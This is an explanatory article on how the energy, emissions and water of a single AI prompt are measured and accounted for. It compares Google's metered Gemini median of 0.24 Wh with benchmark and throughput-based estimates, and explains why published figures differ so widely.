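# The environmental footprint of one AI prompt: energy, emissions, hardware and water

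## What it takes to answer one prompt, and what can be counted

The environmental footprint of an AI prompt is the electricity and water used, and the greenhouse gases emitted, in answering one message to an AI model. Here, "prompt" means both the message and the work of answering it, which engineers also call a request or a query. The computing happens in data centres, buildings that house many servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Much of the impact occurs elsewhere, at power stations and chip factories and in the rivers and aquifers that supply them with water.

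Most accounts start with electricity and measure it in watt-hours (Wh). A watt-hour is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour, so a 10-watt LED bulb uses one in six minutes. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household bills, and one watt-hour equals 3,600 joules, the unit in many engineering papers. Much of the recent discussion is about the figure of 0.24 Wh that *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant. Published figures for a prompt differ by factors of ten to more than a hundred. Some of the difference comes from variation in models and answers, but a large part comes from the boundary, meaning the list of activities whose energy, emissions or water a figure includes.

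### From the message to the answer

A prompt travels over the internet to a data centre, where software sends it to a server with spare capacity. Supporting models may classify the prompt, score or rank material, and help decide which larger model will answer.

The main model runs on accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs) or, at Google, its own tensor processors (TPUs). Software first splits the text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. During the first phase, called prefill, the model processes all the input tokens together and stores intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid repeating the same calculations later. During the next phase, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A 300-token answer therefore takes about 300 passes through the model.

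Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units fully busy, as *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains, so the chip draws high power for a short time. During decode, the chip spends most of its time fetching the cache and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from memory. It draws less power than during prefill, but for much longer.

Batching saves energy because the prompts in a batch share each fetch of the weights. Once a chip has fetched them to produce one user's next token, it can use them for other users' next tokens too. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) notes that memory limits batch size, because every prompt needs its own cache and the cache grows with the length of the text. Large batches can also slow each answer down, so an operator who promises fast replies gives up some efficiency. Some operators run prefill and decode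 on separate accelerators, so a single prompt uses energy on two sets of machines.

Because a chip works on many prompts at once, no instrument can read the energy of one of them directly. Someone has to measure a stretch of work and divide. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, do this for a batch of B prompts that each receive N output tokens:

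Energy of the batch = fixed energy + N × energy per decode step

Energy per prompt = energy of the batch ÷ B

Energy per output token = energy of the batch ÷ (B × N)

The fixed energy covers prefill and setting up the answer. Suppose ten prompts share a batch, the fixed energy for the batch is 1,000 joules, and each step takes 20 joules and adds one token to every answer. With 100-token answers, the batch uses 3,000 joules, or 300 per prompt and 3 per token. With 400-token answers, it uses 9,000 joules, or 900 per prompt and 2.25 per token. The longer answers therefore use less energy per token but three times as much per prompt.

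Choosing between those two figures means choosing a functional unit, the unit of service to which a footprint is assigned. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) compares several. Requests are easy to count, but a one-token classification and a 4,000-token conversation each count as one. Counting tokens reflects the length of the answer but works only for text. Device-seconds, the time a processor spends on the job, track hardware use most closely, but few users would know how to interpret them. Energy per token depends on the hardware, the serving software and the workload as well as the model, according to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

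### The server, the standby machine and the building

An accelerator needs a host, the ordinary processor and memory that feed it data. Demand varies through the day and machines fail, so operators also keep idle capacity, meaning servers that are powered and ready but not answering prompts. The servers also depend on transformers, batteries that bridge power cuts, and cooling equipment, all of which use or lose electricity.

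A hypothetical server shows how these parts add up. Its eight accelerators draw a total of 4 kilowatts while answering 10,000 prompts an hour, or 0.40 Wh per prompt. The host, fans and power supply losses draw another kilowatt, which raises the figure to 0.50 Wh. The operator also keeps one server on standby for every four busy ones. It draws 2 kilowatts, which adds half a kilowatt per busy server and brings the figure to 0.55 Wh. The site's cooling and power conversion add another 20 percent, for a total of 0.66 Wh. The chip-only figure is about 40 percent lower than the whole-site figure for the same prompts, though both are correct.

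Which of these numbers a researcher gets depends largely on where they measure. Vellaisamy and colleagues read an NVIDIA GPU's energy counter before and after a run, which gives the first kind of figure. The test suite *TokenPowerBench* (2025) adds counters for the host's processor and memory, and measures the whole server's power with the server's built-in sensors or a meter in the rack. The figure includes standby machines only if someone measures the whole fleet, and cooling only if there is a meter for the site.

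Operators measure a data centre's overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total electricity the site uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A site that uses 120 kWh to deliver 100 kWh to its servers has a PUE of 1.2. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 2* (2026), requires twelve months of data and counts cooling, lighting and electrical losses in the total. It also lets operators meter the computing equipment at different points. An operator who meters at the output of the battery system counts the wiring losses beyond that point as computing, which lowers the PUE and makes the site look more efficient.

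Many estimates multiply a chip reading by PUE to get a figure for the site. For the invented server, that gives 0.40 × 1.2 = 0.48 Wh, well below 0.66 Wh. The result is too low because PUE should be applied to the energy of all the computing equipment, and the chip reading leaves out the host and the standby machine. A low PUE also doesn't show that servers are busy. Standby servers count as computing equipment, so an operator could double their number without raising the PUE.

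### Power plants, factories and the training run

Carbon accountants convert electricity use into emissions with an emission factor, the grams of CO2e they assign to each kilowatt-hour. CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses each greenhouse gas as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. Over a century, a kilogram of methane counts as roughly 28 kilograms of CO2. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the invented prompt's 0.66 Wh causes 0.26 grams of CO2e.

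Companies sort their emissions into three Scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company emits itself, such as exhaust from its backup generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its value chain, including the manufacture of its servers. A data-centre operator might report 1 tonne in Scope 1, 70 tonnes in Scope 2 and 29 tonnes in Scope 3. The Scope depends on which company is reporting, so emissions from a gas plant are Scope 1 for the power company and Scope 2 for the data centre that buys its electricity.

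Accountants have two methods for calculating Scope 2 emissions. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid where the company consumes electricity. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted for, including through clean-energy certificates. Suppose a data centre uses 100 kWh on a grid that averages 400 grams per kWh, and has contracts for 75 kWh of wind power. Its location-based emissions are 40 kilograms. Its market-based emissions are 10 kilograms, if the remaining 25 kWh are counted at the grid average. Elsworth and colleagues use the market-based method. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, an industry standard for software emissions, prohibits it. Researchers disagree about which method better describes a company's real effect.

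Hardware also has embodied emissions, which come from making, transporting and disposing of equipment and buildings. To assign them to a prompt, an accountant amortises them, spreading the one-time impact over the service that follows. The Green Software Foundation gives the example of a device with 1,000 kilograms of embodied emissions and a life of four years. Each reserved hour accounts for about 28 grams, or 14 grams if a program reserves half the device. Reserved hours count whether or not the machine does any work, so a standby server adds embodied emissions as well as electricity use. If the invented server and its quarter share of a standby machine have 5,000 kilograms of embodied emissions, that comes to 143 grams an hour, or 0.014 grams per prompt.

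A model also has a one-time footprint from training. Before release, developers run huge amounts of text through it and adjust its weights, often for months. Bashir and colleagues' basic formula for each request's share divides total training emissions by all the requests the model serves in its lifetime. Accountants can divide hardware emissions by years of use, which they can predict fairly well, but nobody knows how many prompts a model will answer before a better one replaces it. If training used 12,500 megawatt-hours and caused 5,000 tonnes of CO2e, each prompt's share would be 0.1 grams over 50 billion prompts, or 1 gram over 5 billion. The training total also depends on whether the developer counts only the final run or includes the failed runs and experiments that led up to it.

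Water is used at three points, one of which is cooling the data centre. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and many data centres remove it by evaporating water in cooling towers. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes withdrawal, the water a site takes in, from consumption, the part that does not return to the local water supply. A tower that takes in 10 litres, evaporates 8 and discharges 2 has withdrawn 10 and consumed 8. The tower has to discharge some water because minerals build up in it as it circulates.

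The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 9* (2022) defines water usage effectiveness (WUE) as on-site water consumption, meaning water in minus water out, divided by the energy the computing equipment uses. A site that consumes 100 litres while its servers use 100 kWh has a WUE of 1 litre per kilowatt-hour. Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, can bring this close to zero, but they usually need more electricity, and most power plants consume water too. Li and colleagues estimate this off-site water as an average over the grid's energy sources, weighted by how much each one generates. If half the electricity comes from plants that consume 5 litres per kilowatt-hour and half from plants that consume 1 litre, the off-site factor is 3 litres per kilowatt-hour. Chip factories also need ultrapure water to process silicon wafers and more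 water for cooling. An accountant spreads that water over the life of the server, as with embodied emissions.

### The accounting identities

Put together, these definitions give three sums, in which every quantity covers the same period and "prompts" is the number answered in it.

Electricity per prompt = (energy of accelerators + hosts + idle machines) × PUE ÷ prompts

Emissions per prompt = electricity per prompt × emission factor + (direct emissions + amortised hardware emissions) ÷ prompts

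Water per prompt = computing energy per prompt × WUE + electricity per prompt × off-site water factor + amortised manufacturing water ÷ prompts

The emissions formula follows Elsworth and colleagues, and the water formula follows Li and colleagues. Training adds a term to each sum when the boundary includes it. The water formula uses two energy figures. WUE is measured per unit of computing energy, so it must be multiplied by computing energy alone. The power plant, however, has to generate all the electricity that enters the site, including electricity for cooling.

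If the invented server has a WUE of 1 litre per kilowatt-hour (the same as 1 millilitre per watt-hour) and an off-site factor of 3, each prompt uses 0.55 millilitres of water on site and 1.98 off site. If manufacturing took 35,000 litres, spreading that over four years adds about a litre an hour, or 0.1 millilitres per prompt. The total is 2.6 millilitres. Excluding the backup generators, emissions are 0.26 grams from electricity plus 0.014 from hardware, or 0.28 grams.

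### Nested boundaries

The table gives figures for the same invented prompt at seven boundaries, each of which includes the one above it. Emissions are location-based, and the electricity column covers data centres but not factories. The last row assumes that training ran at a similar site and that the model serves 50 billion prompts.

| Boundary | What it adds | Electricity | Emissions | Water |
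|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Accelerators at work | 0.40 Wh | – | – |
| Server | Host, fans, power supply | 0.50 Wh | – | – |
| Fleet | Idle capacity | 0.55 Wh | – | – |
| Site | Cooling and power conversion | 0.66 Wh | – | 0.55 mL |
| Electricity supply | Emissions and water of power plants | 0.66 Wh | 0.26 g | 2.5 mL |
| Hardware life cycle | Making and disposal of equipment | 0.66 Wh | 0.28 g | 2.6 mL |
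| Model life cycle | Training | 0.91 Wh | 0.38 g | 3.6 mL |

The figures can only rise from row to row because the prompt, the model and the machines stay the same. The order can easily reverse between two real studies. For example, a whole-site figure for a small model with short answers may be far lower than a chip-only figure for a large model that runs one prompt at a time.

The table has no rows for the networks that carry the message or the phone or laptop that displays the answer, though these also use electricity. Elsworth and colleagues exclude external networks and users' devices because Google does not control them, while the Green Software Foundation lists both among the things a software boundary may include. For AI systems, the foundation has since divided the accounting according to who can act on each part. Its announcement *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes a provider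 score for development, training and deployment, and a consumer score for running and monitoring the model.

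## Energy per prompt metered in Google's working fleet

Only the operator of a commercial AI service can meter the machines that run it. Google has done this for its Gemini assistant, and Elsworth and colleagues, all Google employees, published the method and results in August 2025. They found that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. This figure covers accelerators, hosts, idle capacity and building overhead, which is the "site" boundary in the table above.

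Few other published figures cover as much of the system as Google's. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, records which parts of the system each of 132 energy figures includes. Of these, 127 include accelerators and 112 include hosts, but only Google's fully includes idle capacity.

### From power supplies to prompts

Elsworth and colleagues started with a list of every language model behind the Gemini app, including the models that write answers and the supporting models for ranking and routing. Google tags its computing jobs and records which machines it assigns to each, so the researchers could match every model to the machines that ran it.

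Each machine, which Google calls an AI computer, has one tray with the host's processor and memory and one or more trays of accelerators. Google measured the trays' power at the power supplies while the machines were answering real users, so the readings include everything in each tray. For the same work, such a reading is probably a little higher than one from a GPU's own energy counter, which Vellaisamy and colleagues used.

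The calculation needs these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P_host | Average power of the host during the hour |
| P_accel | Average power of the accelerators during the hour |
| P_total | Average power of the whole machine, P_host + P_accel |
| P_idle | Power that the machine draws when idle |
| t_total | Time for which a model has the machine |
| t_idle | Part of that time in which the machine is idle |
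| PUE | Power usage effectiveness of the campus where the machine stands |
| Q | Number of user prompts in the same period |

The sign Σ below means a sum over all the machines and hours in the period.

E_total = Σ (P_total × t_total × PUE)

E_overhead = Σ (P_total × t_total × (PUE − 1))

E_idle = Σ (P_idle × t_idle)

E_active = E_total − E_overhead − E_idle

E_host = E_active × P_host ÷ P_total

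E_accelerators = E_active × P_accel ÷ P_total

Energy per prompt = E_total ÷ Q

E_total is the electricity the machines use plus their share of the building's electricity. Subtracting the building's part and the energy machines use while idle leaves E_active, the energy they use while working. The calculation then splits E_active between host and accelerators in proportion to their average power. Dividing any component by Q gives its energy per prompt.

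Suppose a machine averages 2 kilowatts over an hour, 0.6 for the host and 1.4 for the accelerators. It is idle for 15 minutes of that hour, drawing 0.8 kilowatts, and the campus has a PUE of 1.1. The total is 2.2 kWh, including 0.2 kWh of overhead and 0.2 kWh of idle energy. The host accounts for 30 percent of the remaining 1.8 kWh, or 0.54 kWh, and the accelerators for the other 1.26 kWh. If the machine answered 10,000 prompts in that hour, each used 0.22 Wh.

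This machine is idle for a quarter of the hour, but idling uses only 9 percent of its electricity because an idle machine draws less power. A small idle share of energy in the results therefore doesn't mean that machines are rarely idle. A machine also counts as active when it runs a batch that is far from full, so any energy wasted that way is included in the host and accelerator figures.

Elsworth and colleagues collect data for at least a day at a time. Prompts are so short by comparison that those still in progress when collection starts or ends make no measurable difference. The published equations have no separate term for the routing and ranking models, so a reader can't tell how much of the total those models account for.

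### The result for May 2025

The table gives each component's energy use in watt-hours per prompt. The right-hand column shows the fleet average, which is the main result. The middle column covers only the tenth of Google's data centres that used the least energy per prompt.

| Component | Most efficient 10% of data centres | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Host | 0.04 | 0.06 |
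| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Overhead | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 0.17 | 0.24 |

Across the fleet, accelerators use 58 percent of the energy, hosts 25 percent, idle machines 10 percent and overhead 8 percent (the shares sum to 101 because of rounding). A kilowatt-hour is enough for about 4,200 median prompts. The median prompt uses as much electricity as a 100-watt television does in just under nine seconds.

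The breakdown can help anyone who has measured only accelerator energy estimate the total. Accelerators account for 58% of Google's full figure, so the full figure is 1.72 times the accelerator energy (1 / 0.58). Journalists at MIT Technology Review had earlier doubled GPU readings for the same purpose. Bahi adopted 1.72 to make accelerator-only estimates comparable with the others in the database.

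The factor is specific to Google, however, and depends partly on the company's unusually low overhead. Google's average PUE is 1.09. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, a later Google paper (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), reports an average of 1.56 from the Uptime Institute's 2024 survey of data-centre operators. If the same machines had answered the same prompts in a building with that PUE, the 0.22 Wh of computing energy would have become 0.34 Wh with overhead included, and the factor would have been about 2.5.

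### Why the narrow method gives 0.10 Wh

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, meant to resemble what a researcher gets by running a benchmark on a busy accelerator. They stress that the comprehensive figure is 2.4 times as high. Google's announcement, *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), describes the narrow method as counting only active TPU and GPU consumption, which would lead a reader to conclude that the measurement boundary accounts for the whole gap.

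The wider boundary accounts for only part of the gap between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh, because the narrow method also uses different data centres. It takes its accelerator readings from the most efficient tenth, shown in the middle column of the table. Moving from those sites to the whole fleet raises the accelerator energy from 0.10 to 0.14 Wh, a factor of 1.4, with no change in what is counted. The boundary effect is the further rise from 0.14 to 0.24 Wh, a factor of 1.7, when hosts, idle machines and overhead are added.

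In watt-hours, the contribution of each change depends on the order. Widening the boundary at the efficient sites first adds 0.07 Wh, for a total of 0.17 Wh, and moving to the whole fleet then adds another 0.07 Wh. In the original order, moving to the whole fleet added 0.04 Wh and widening the boundary then added 0.10 Wh. Factors describe the gap better because they are 1.7 for the boundary and 1.4 for the sites in either order.

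Bahi arrived at 0.17 Wh by a different method, multiplying the narrow figure by 1.72, and attributes the remaining gap to utilisation, meaning how fully the machines are used. A benchmark run on a machine that is busier than a real fleet will therefore understate production energy even after its boundary is corrected.

Google also attributes the lower energy at its best sites to higher utilisation, which is plausible because fuller batches use less energy per prompt. But the researchers chose the sites by their energy per prompt, not by how busy they were, so some may have qualified because they had newer chips or a larger share of easy prompts. The published data do not separate these influences, so the 1.4 figure measures the effect of choosing the best sites and only approximates the effect of utilisation.

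Elsworth and colleagues give conflicting emissions and water figures for the narrow method. They give 0.01 grams of CO2e and 0.15 millilitres of water in the text, but 0.02 grams and 0.12 millilitres in the results table. Bahi noticed the mismatch while compiling the database, and Vahdat and Dean use the table's values. The table's water figure fits the paper's own method, since 0.10 Wh at Google's 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour comes to 0.12 millilitres.

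The emissions are harder to reproduce. The table's 0.02 grams includes 0.016 grams from electricity, but 0.10 Wh at Google's emission factor of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour gives 0.009 grams. An energy use of 0.17 Wh would give 0.016 grams, so the researchers may have counted all four components at the efficient sites. The comprehensive results, 0.03 grams of emissions and 0.26 millilitres of water, are the same in the text and the table.

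### What "median" means here

Elsworth and colleagues found that a small share of prompts, either with high token counts or served by models with low utilisation, use a disproportionate amount of energy. Because these outliers vary a lot over time, an average would shift with them. The researchers therefore chose the median, the middle value when all prompts are ranked by energy use.

Google estimated the median energy per prompt by ranking models rather than individual prompts, because no one can meter a single prompt in a shared batch. For each day, it calculated every model's average energy per prompt and sorted the models from lowest to highest. It then counted prompts up the ranking until it reached half the day's total. The day's figure is the average energy per prompt of the model that served this halfway prompt. Google calculated the monthly figure in the same way.

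An invented service with three models shows what follows from this.

| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 0.10 Wh |
| Medium | 35% | 0.24 Wh |
| Large | 25% | 2.00 Wh |

The small model handles the first 40 percent of prompts in the ranking, so the median prompt goes to the medium model and uses 0.24 Wh. The average is 0.62 Wh, so a million prompts on this service would use about 620 kWh, while multiplying the median by a million gives 240 kWh. For the same reason, multiplying Google's median of 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts does not give the Gemini app's total electricity use.

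Now suppose that people start giving the large model much longer tasks, and its average doubles to 4.00 Wh. The service's electricity use rises by 80 percent, but the median stays at 0.24 Wh. Long prompts to the medium model would raise the median, because the median is that model's average. Google's figure therefore reflects long prompts sent to the middle-ranked model but is almost unaffected by those sent to higher-ranked models.

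This matters most for people whose use is far from typical. The sustainable-computing writer Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, points out that the number of tokens grows during a conversation, so a late message in a long chat can take much more computation than the first. Bahi's reference value for models that reason at length before answering is 4.7 Wh, about 14 times the value for a short chat answer, though nearly all the estimates behind it come from a single modelling study. Mytton would like Google to publish figures per token, as well as the 90th and 99th percentiles to show how much energy the heaviest prompts use.

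The median can also jump when traffic shifts between models, even if none of them becomes more efficient. If the invented service moves 15 percent of all prompts from the medium model to the small one, the small model handles 55 percent of prompts and the median drops from 0.24 to 0.10 Wh. The average energy per prompt falls by only 3 percent.

### The 33-fold fall in a year

Elsworth and colleagues report that the median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than in May 2024. Vahdat and colleagues later gave the May 2024 figure as 7.91 Wh. That is more than double Alex de Vries's 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh for a ChatGPT request, which is now the highest in Bahi's collection for a short chat answer. The two figures are for different companies' services, but they suggest that some old estimates look too high today mainly because they are old.

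Google attributes the 33-fold fall in energy per prompt to a 23-fold reduction from improvements to the models and a 1.4-fold reduction from better use of the machines. Multiplied together, these give about 32, which matches 33 within rounding. Google also lists its custom chips and efficient buildings among the reasons for lower emissions per prompt. Unless it counts them under one of those two headings, they can have contributed very little to the fall in energy.

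Several techniques contributed to the 23-fold figure, but Elsworth and colleagues do not say how much each one contributed. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its network for any given prompt, which they say cuts computation and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer digits, so the chip has less data to move. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, which is more efficient than having the large model produce them one by one.

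Google also trains smaller models, such as Gemini Flash, to imitate larger ones, a process called distillation. A smaller model uses less energy per token and answers faster, so Google can batch more prompts together without making users wait. Google's software also moves models between machines as demand changes, so that fewer accelerators sit idle.

Because of how Google calculates the median, some of the fall may come from a change in which model serves the median prompt. If most prompts went to a large model in May 2024 and to a Flash model a year later, the median would drop by the full difference between the two. The prompts that moved would use less energy, and Google would presumably class the saving as a model improvement. But no single model would necessarily have become 33 times more efficient, and prompts that still need the largest models may have seen a much smaller reduction.

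The prompts may also have changed. Vahdat and Dean write that answers improved over the year, which makes the saving more impressive. Neither they nor Elsworth and colleagues report whether the typical message or answer became longer or shorter. Without token counts for both years, readers cannot use the fall in energy per prompt to calculate the change in energy per token.

The per-prompt figure also doesn't show that Google's electricity use fell. That use rose by 37 percent in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), but the total covers the whole company, including model training and services unrelated to Gemini. Elsworth and colleagues do not publish the number of prompts, Q in the energy equations, so outsiders can't work out whether the Gemini app used more or less electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

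### What the study leaves out

Google counts energy uses that are material and under its operational control, meaning that Google can change how the equipment behaves. This excludes external networks and users' devices. Google counts links between accelerators in the same machine but leaves out the rest of the data-centre network, because Elsworth and colleagues estimate that it uses negligible energy for a text prompt. Mytton notes that they give no number to support this.

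Elsworth and colleagues limit the study to answering prompts, leaving out data storage and deferring training to future work. Google controls both, so lack of control can't explain why the study excludes them. This limit is reasonable for a study of serving, but it makes 0.24 Wh a partial figure even for activities entirely under Google's control.

The study also omits images and video. When Google released it, Savannah Goodman, the company's head of advanced energy labs, told reporters that there was little consensus on how to measure even text generation. Google started with text because people had asked about it most consistently, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts*.

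Elsworth and colleagues do not report token counts or explain why they left them out, which makes their result especially hard to compare with others. The median of 0.24 Wh is 864 joules, which is 4.3 joules per output token if answers average 200 tokens and 1.4 if they average 600. A researcher who has measured an open model at 2 joules per token could not tell whether Google's system is more or less efficient.

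Mytton also questions the study's coverage. It covers models that serve the Gemini app, so it leaves out the AI answers in Google Search and the Gemini models that other companies use through Google Cloud. It is also unclear whether the measurements include any of the buildings operated by other firms, such as those in London, where Google runs some of its cloud services. Mytton adds that the paper does not precisely define a prompt.

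### The age of the figure

The May 2025 result is still the latest that Google has published. Vahdat and colleagues used it in April 2026. Two months later, Google's *2026 Environmental Report* had no new per-prompt figure among its highlights. The full report repeats the 33-fold fall, according to The Heart of Tech's newsletter article *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. Google's web page *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* also repeats it. Bahi's database, from October 2026, contains only the two values from the 2025 paper.

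In November 2026 the press was still quoting the study's water figure, for example in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026). The measurement was 18 months old by then, and energy per median prompt had changed by a factor of 33 in the 12 months before it was made. Google calls the result a "point-in-time analysis" and warns that energy per median prompt will change as it adds models and as people use the assistant differently. It also says that no third party has verified the data. Outside researchers can check the arithmetic, but they would need Google's power readings and prompt counts to repeat the measurement.

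## Energy per prompt from test servers and throughput models

Researchers outside the AI companies can also measure the energy of a prompt by running a model with public weights on their own server, or estimate it for a commercial service from the service's response speed and a guess at its hardware. These methods have produced figures from 0.04 Wh to about 4 Wh for a short chat answer. Model size accounts for some of this range, but much of it comes from how many prompts share the server, which the researcher has to choose or assume.

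### Measuring a server at different loads

Researchers using test servers often read the GPU's energy counter before and after a run. Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, wait for the GPU to finish all pending work before each reading, and exclude model loading and two warm-up runs. They do not subtract the power the GPU would have drawn while idle, so the slower a job is, the more idle energy its measured total includes.

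Some researchers estimate energy use by multiplying the running time by the GPU's maximum rated power instead of its measured power. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* that this can overstate energy use by a factor of 4.1. GPUs rarely draw their maximum power while generating text, because they spend much of the decode phase waiting for data from memory.

A GPU reading also misses the electricity used by the rest of the server. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the GPUs, the host and the whole machine at once on a server with two recent NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. The GPUs used 55 to 59 percent of the electricity. An earlier study of data-centre servers, which they cite, put the GPU share at about 60 percent.

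Correcting for the missing parts less than doubles a figure, but the load on the server can change it many times over. Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters (weights), and sent it chat prompts at increasing rates.

| Prompts arriving per second | Server power | Output tokens per second | Energy per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,185 W | 401 | 2.96 J |
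| 4 | 1,327 W | 1,158 | 1.15 J |
| 16 | 1,375 W | 1,494 | 0.92 J |

Between the first row of the table and the last, power rises by 16 percent while output nearly quadruples, because the server batches up to about 20 prompts. When the same server solved maths problems one at a time, it produced only about 48 tokens per second and used about 30 joules per token. At that rate, a 400-token answer takes 3.3 Wh, compared with 0.10 Wh for the same model and machine at the busiest rate in the table.

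### One prompt at a time or a full batch

The two best-known public benchmarks test models under opposite load conditions. AI Energy Score, from Salesforce and Hugging Face (a company that hosts open models), runs every model with a batch size of one, meaning one prompt at a time. According to Elsworth and colleagues, this is meant to make models comparable. The benchmark focuses on GPU energy, and its designers suggest adding 30 percent for the host and applying a PUE of 1.2.

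ML.ENERGY, which Chung and colleagues run at the University of Michigan, imitates a busy commercial service. They submit all the test prompts at once to vLLM, a widely used serving program, so that a queue forms. They count only what they call the steady state, the period when the batch is as large as the server's settings allow.

Energy per request = (energy in steady state ÷ output tokens in steady state) × average output tokens per request

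Suppose a server uses 600,000 joules in that period to generate 400,000 tokens, and answers average 300 tokens. Each token takes 1.5 joules, so each request takes 450 joules, or 0.125 Wh. The method leaves out the start and end of the run, when batches are smaller and each prompt uses more energy. The result therefore applies to a server that always has prompts waiting, but few services have enough demand for that overnight.

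Elsworth and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, used about 1.72 Wh per prompt in a benchmark with a batch size of one and 0.28 Wh in one with realistic batching, a sixfold gap. Both benchmarks start from GPU readings, so server components left out of the measurements explain little of the gap. At 16-bit precision the model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and the GPUs must fetch all of them for every new token. With a batch size of one, the energy for each fetch goes to a single answer instead of being shared among several.

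Kashaniyan and Jannesari isolated this effect by running two small models on A100s, an older type of NVIDIA GPU. Each model answered the same maths question eight times, in batches of different sizes, and the total amount of text varied by no more than about 1 percent. Writing the answers one at a time took 4.6 to 4.9 times as much GPU energy as writing all eight together, and writing them in two batches of four took 1.6 to 1.7 times as much. Eight is a small batch for a commercial server, so batching alone could plausibly account for a sixfold gap, although differences in software and answer length may also contribute.

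Batch size can change which of two models looks more efficient. Chung and colleagues compared Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Phi-3 Small, with 7 billion. Mini needs three times as much memory for its key-value cache, so fewer prompts fit in a batch. With large batches, the bigger model can use less energy per answer. A ranking made at batch size one may therefore be wrong for a busy service, which weakens the case for testing at batch size one even to compare models.

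Operators also choose how much speed to give up for efficiency. Chung and colleagues cut Llama 3.1 8B's energy per answer by 44 percent from that of the fastest configuration by allowing 77 milliseconds per token. That is still faster than most people read. Energy per answer also depends on the answer's length. Mistral Large's answers were on average 36 percent longer than those of Mixtral 8×7B, another model from the French company Mistral.

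The oldest measurements show the effect of load. In 2022 Luccioni and colleagues reported about 4 Wh per prompt for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, averaged over 18 days without batching. They counted the GPUs, processors and memory. Samsi and colleagues' *From Words to Watts* (2023) measured only GPUs, which were kept busy, and found about 0.3 Wh per response for Meta's LLaMA 65B. Both studies used models and chips now several generations old, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

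### Serving software, number formats and quiet servers

*Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026), a later study by Hugging Face's own researchers, measured how much energy batching and faster software can save compared with a batch size of one. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, the GPU that most recent benchmarks use. Handling requests one after another with a standard software library took 0.12 Wh per request. Dedicated serving software, which adds new requests to the batch as they arrive, cut this to 0.0096 Wh, a 12.5-fold reduction that combines the effects of batching and faster code. With the same serving software, the 70-billion-parameter version used as little as 0.024 Wh per request, a fifth of what the 8B model had used without it. Answers were short, typically 10 to 300 tokens.

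Delavande and colleagues also report 0.0011 Wh per request when requests arrive exactly half a second apart, which they describe as a hundredfold saving. This is hard to reconcile with the GPU's idle power, which they give as about 120 watts. At that power, an idle GPU uses 60 joules, or 0.017 Wh, in half a second, which is 15 times the energy reported per request. Either the measurement left out most of the waiting time or the requests came faster than described. The 12.5-fold improvement is a safer estimate of the saving.

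In their tests of quantisation, moving from 32-bit numbers to shorter formats cut prefill energy by up to a factor of four in the larger models. During decode, however, an 8-bit format often used two to three times as much energy as the 32-bit one. The software had to unpack the compressed numbers before each calculation, and the GPU kept drawing power while it waited between many small operations. These decode results apply to small batches and one software library, so they do not rule out savings on busy servers whose chips handle 8-bit numbers directly.

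Most benchmarks keep the server busy, but many organisations run a model for a few dozen employees. *WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) uses the Watt Counts dataset, which covers such cases. It contains measurements of 50 language models on 10 types of NVIDIA GPU, both at full load and with prompts arriving at random, on average about one or twenty a minute (0.017 or 0.33 per second). At low load, Llama 3.1 8B drew up to 43 percent less power on the smaller A30 GPU than on an H100.

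When a server receives one prompt a minute, idle power accounts for most of the energy per prompt. A GPU that draws 120 watts when idle uses 2 Wh between prompts, whatever the model or the length of the answer. A figure of 2 Wh per prompt can therefore be accurate for a private server but several times too high for a popular chatbot.

### Estimates from response speed

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models, so outsiders have to estimate the energy those models use. In 2023, de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT request used about 3 Wh, assuming a model with 175 billion parameters running on A100 GPUs. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 Wh, assuming that OpenAI's GPT-4o ran on newer H100s and used about 100 billion parameters for each token.

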